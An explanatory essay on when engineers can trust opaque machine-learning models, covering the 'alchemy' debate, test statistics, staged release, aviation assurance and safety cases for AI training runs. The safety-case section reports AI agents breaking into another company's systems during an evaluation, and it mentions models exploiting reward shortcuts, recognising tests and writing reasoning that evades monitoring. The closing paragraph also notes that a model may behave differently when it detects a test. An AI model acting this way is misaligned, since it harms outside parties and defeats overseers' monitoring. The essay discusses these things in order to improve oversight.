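In December 2017, the Google researcher Ali Rahimi accepted an award at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and said in his speech that the field had become "alchemy". He had written the speech with Benjamin Recht. Rahimi did not deny that the methods worked. He said alchemists had also made real advances in metallurgy, dyes and glass, but their theories were wrong and some of their treatments harmed people. He thought a poorly understood method was acceptable for a photo-sharing service but not for healthcare.

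Rahimi's best argument was that when a method stopped working, engineers had no tested theory for identifying which parts of it were fragile. For example, a small change in how a software library rounded numbers had ruined a colleague's model. Rahimi also criticised the usual explanation of batch normalisation, a popular method that rescales a layer's signals using averages over the current batch. Its inventors had said that it worked by reducing shifts in the distribution of each layer's inputs during training. Rahimi wanted simple experiments that would test such explanations one at a time.

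Yann LeCun, who then led Facebook's AI research, replied that engineering often comes before theory. People built telescopes before they had a theory of optics, and steam engines before thermodynamics. He also argued that researchers who use only methods they can analyse may miss better ones. For more than a decade, many researchers had neglected neural networks in favour of methods with better guarantees, despite good evidence that the networks worked.

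In 2018, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues tested the accepted explanation for batch normalisation, which was that it helps training by reducing shifts in the distributions of layer inputs. They added noise after the normalisation step, so that the distributions shifted more than in a network without normalisation. The noisy network still trained about as well as one with ordinary batch normalisation. The explanation was therefore probably wrong, as Rahimi had suspected, but engineers had been right to use the method.

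Later work also supports both sides. Networks train well at the edge of stability, where the classical calculation predicts divergence, so engineers who used only settings that the calculation predicts are stable would have trained more slowly. Researchers also found scaling laws by measurement before anyone could fully explain them. But the rule for transferring learning rates from narrow to wide networks came from mathematical analysis, and it saves expensive trial and error. DeepSeek's engineers stopped the loss spikes in a 2026 model without fully understanding why their remedies worked, a situation much like the one Rahimi had described.

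LeCun was largely right about how the field would progress, but Rahimi's complaint is still valid for engineers who must explain a failure. The steam engine illustrates both points. Boilers often exploded in the nineteenth century, and engineers made them safer with pressure tests, inspections and safety valves, which did not require a complete theory of heat.

### What a thousand successful tests prove

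Suppose a model passes 1,000 independent tests without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is 5 per cent when p is about 0.3 per cent and smaller when p is higher. The engineer can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 0.3 per cent. For n tests without a failure, the limit is roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The table gives exact values.

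| Tests passed without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% |

The calculation doesn't depend on how the model works or was trained, so an engineer can use it for a neural network that nobody understands, an evolved circuit or a program written by hand. It does require several other conditions to hold.

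The tests must resemble the inputs the model will receive in use. If only 20 of the 1,000 test photographs were taken at night, the results are compatible with a failure rate of up to almost 14 per cent at night. The tests must also be independent. If they consist of 20 photographs of each of 50 patients, and the model tends to get all of a patient's photographs right or all of them wrong, they count as little more than 50 tests, and the results are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 6 per cent. Finally, the tests must detect failures, unlike those that accepted an empty list as correctly sorted.

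Choosing between models can also invalidate an upper limit on the failure rate estimated from tests. Suppose an engineer trains 20 models, each with a true failure rate of 0.3 per cent, and keeps any that passes all 1,000 tests. Each has a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck, but if their failures are unrelated, there is about a 64 per cent chance that at least one of the 20 will pass. The engineer therefore needs to test the chosen model on new cases.

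The limit on the failure rate also no longer applies after retraining, because retraining produces a different model. The old tests may still be useful, but the engineer has to run them again on the new model. To trust the training procedure itself, the engineer has to test the models it produces over many runs. If 20 runs with different seeds all produce acceptable models, up to 14 per cent of future runs could still fail. It takes 59 successes in a row to bring that limit below 5 per cent. That many training runs may cost more than the whole project, even if a thousand tests of one model take only minutes.

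### Practices before and after release

Engineers can check the training procedure by reporting results from several random seeds. Suppose accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, and an engineer makes a change that has no effect. With one run before the change and one after, the second will be better by at least 0.4 points about 29 per cent of the time. With 20 runs of each version, the average will improve by at least that amount less than 1 per cent of the time. The self-driving developer could use repeated runs to tell whether a change had really fixed the bug, if the company could afford them.

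Engineers who need to trust only one model can freeze it by storing the accepted weights under a version number, together with the code that prepares the inputs. That code matters because even a different way of resizing photographs can change the model's answers. Freezing is harder when another company runs the model. Hopkins and Booth interviewed one property company that had stopped using proprietary models because it couldn't inspect them when something went wrong. Undocumented changes to outside services had also introduced errors into its data.

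Comparing a model with a simple baseline helps show whether training achieved anything. If 2 per cent of the parts from a factory are defective, a program that labels every part as sound is 98 per cent accurate, so a neural network with the same accuracy may have learned nothing useful. If a network does worse than a simple linear model, a likely explanation is an error that produced no warning.

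Staged release limits the damage from failures that the tests missed. At first, the model may run alongside the existing system without affecting decisions. It then handles a small share of the work. With 100,000 requests a day and a failure rate of 0.3 per cent, a full release would cause about 300 failures a day, while a release to 1 per cent of users would cause about three. But a small release takes longer to reveal rare faults. A failure that affects one request in 100,000 would happen about once a day in a full release and about once every 100 days in the small one.

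OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case in which staged release helped. OpenAI gave some employees access to a model designed to work on tasks for long periods, and the model failed in ways that earlier evaluations had not covered. The company suspended access and used the failures to design new evaluations. Before restoring limited access, it also began monitoring the model's whole sequence of actions and gave users more control.

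Monitoring is harder when the correct answers arrive late. A bank may not know for years whether a borrower will repay a loan, so until then its engineers can only watch for changes in the applications and the model's decisions. They can't tell from such a change alone what caused it. If a factory model suddenly rejects 10 per cent of parts instead of 2 per cent, the camera may be dirty or the parts may be worse.

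Engineers can add a conventional program that takes over when monitoring detects a problem. For example, a neural network could steer a drone while a short program checks the drone's distance from obstacles and stops it if it gets too close. Engineers can analyse the short program thoroughly, which they can't do with the network. But this works only if a simple rule can detect danger in time, and no simple rule can detect a wrong medical diagnosis.

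Many organisations rely on people to step in when a model fails. Five of Hopkins and Booth's interviewees said people could override a mistaken model or stop using it. Hopkins and Booth were worried by this reliance because earlier research had shown that people tend to follow a model's prediction even when they would have done better alone.

### How aviation handles learned components

Aviation regulators normally require developers to trace each part of a critical program to a written requirement and to show that tests have exercised all of its code. These checks provide little assurance for a neural network. Its code mostly multiplies and adds, so a few inputs may exercise every line, but its behaviour depends on millions of weights that don't correspond to any written requirement.

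The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has developed an approach called learning assurance. Its 2024 guidance on machine learning, the second issue of a concept paper, covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them. Developers must define the conditions in which the system will operate, show that their data represent those conditions, and keep test data separate from training data. They must then verify both the trained model and the version that will run on the aircraft's computer.

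In its guidance, EASA also asks for evidence that both the learning algorithm and the trained model are stable. The algorithm is stable if small changes in the training data do not change the resulting model much, and the model is stable if small changes in its input do not change its output much.

EASA limits this guidance to models that developers train and freeze before approval, so it does not cover systems that keep learning in service. In November 2025, the agency proposed more formal specifications for trustworthy AI in NPA 2025-07 and opened them for consultation.

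The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA)'s 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* separates "learned" AI, which does not change in operation, from "learning" AI, which does. Engineers can assess each version of a learned system before it enters service. A system that learns in flight could change with every update, and earlier tests would not cover the new version. The roadmap treats the assurance of such systems as a separate problem. The FAA also wants to gain experience with lower-risk uses first.

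For a large passenger aircraft, the usual target for a failure that could cause a crash is less than one in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence through testing alone would take about three billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years for a single aircraft. In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA made a similar argument about ordinary software. Regulators therefore need other evidence for critical functions, such as an analysis of the design or a fallback that limits what a faulty component can do.

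### Safety cases for training runs

In industries such as aviation and nuclear power, developers often present their evidence as a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular context. For example, a drone's developers might argue that it will not hit people because it flies only over empty fields, and support this with tests of the program that keeps it there.

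On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed applying the idea to training. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it argued that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run for the most advanced models. The proposal followed the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during an evaluation, which showed that a model can do harm before anyone has decided to release it.

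The documentation would cover how the model is trained and contained and how its actions are monitored. According to *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* in The Indian Express, OpenAI wants developers to fix tasks that reward unintended shortcuts and to track whether models recognise that they are being tested. Automated graders should not see a model's chain of thought, because training might otherwise teach the model to write reasoning that evades monitoring. Developers should also use partly trained models to search for weaknesses in the models' own containment.

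The guidelines also give people ways to stop a run, which 卜 describes in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report on a Chinese news site. Someone from another team looks for flaws in the safety case and writes a dissenting report, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and each can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically. If engineers discover a problem that undermines the safety case, such as a new security flaw, they have to start a plan for pausing every affected run.

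A safety case is harder to support for a training run than for a frozen model because the weights keep changing. A test at step 10,000 is evidence about the model at that step, but the model at step 20,000 may behave differently. Much of the safety case therefore has to be about containment and monitoring. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) takes this approach. The company relies more on isolation and monitoring during training, when it is less sure how a model will behave, and keeps the models it trains off the live internet. It also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release.

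OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of ability can bring unexpected behaviour. The senior leaders who can veto a run include the head of research and the chief scientist, who may also want it to succeed. The dissenting report and access for auditors could partly offset this. By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and that its new requirements were slowing releases. This suggests the reviews have some effect, but it doesn't show whether they stop the right runs.

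### When distrust goes too far

An engineer can also make the opposite mistake and reject a well-tested model because nobody understands how it was trained. Suppose a factory's inspectors miss 2 per cent of defects, and a network finds all 1,000 defects in a fair test. The network's miss rate is very probably below 0.3 per cent, so rejecting it would let through at least 17 more defects in every 1,000, even if an earlier training run with a different seed had failed.

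A Swedish trial called MASAI shows that such a refusal could mean finding fewer cancers. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to standard breast screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening in which software first estimated the risk. One radiologist then read most of the low-risk scans, two read the high-risk ones, and the software marked suspicious areas. In results published in 2025, screening with the software found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it. False alarms were about equally common, and the radiologists had 44 per cent fewer scans to read. Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, since some would never have caused harm. But in results reported in 2026, cancers diagnosed between screenings were no more common with the software. The trial is strong evidence for that software, used with radiologists in that screening programme,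 but it does not cover a retrained version.

People may also judge a model's mistakes more harshly than their own. In experiments published in 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey let some participants watch a statistical model make forecasts before choosing to rely on it or on a person. Those who had seen the model make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it outperform the person.

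Opaque training is a good reason for caution when testing cannot settle whether a model can be trusted. This happens when the acceptable failure rate is too low to measure, when conditions in use will differ from those in the tests, or when the model may detect a test and behave differently. After 1,000 tests without a failure, an engineer could reasonably let a network sort machine parts, where a missed defect means a refund, but would need far more evidence to let it fly a passenger aircraft without a fallback.
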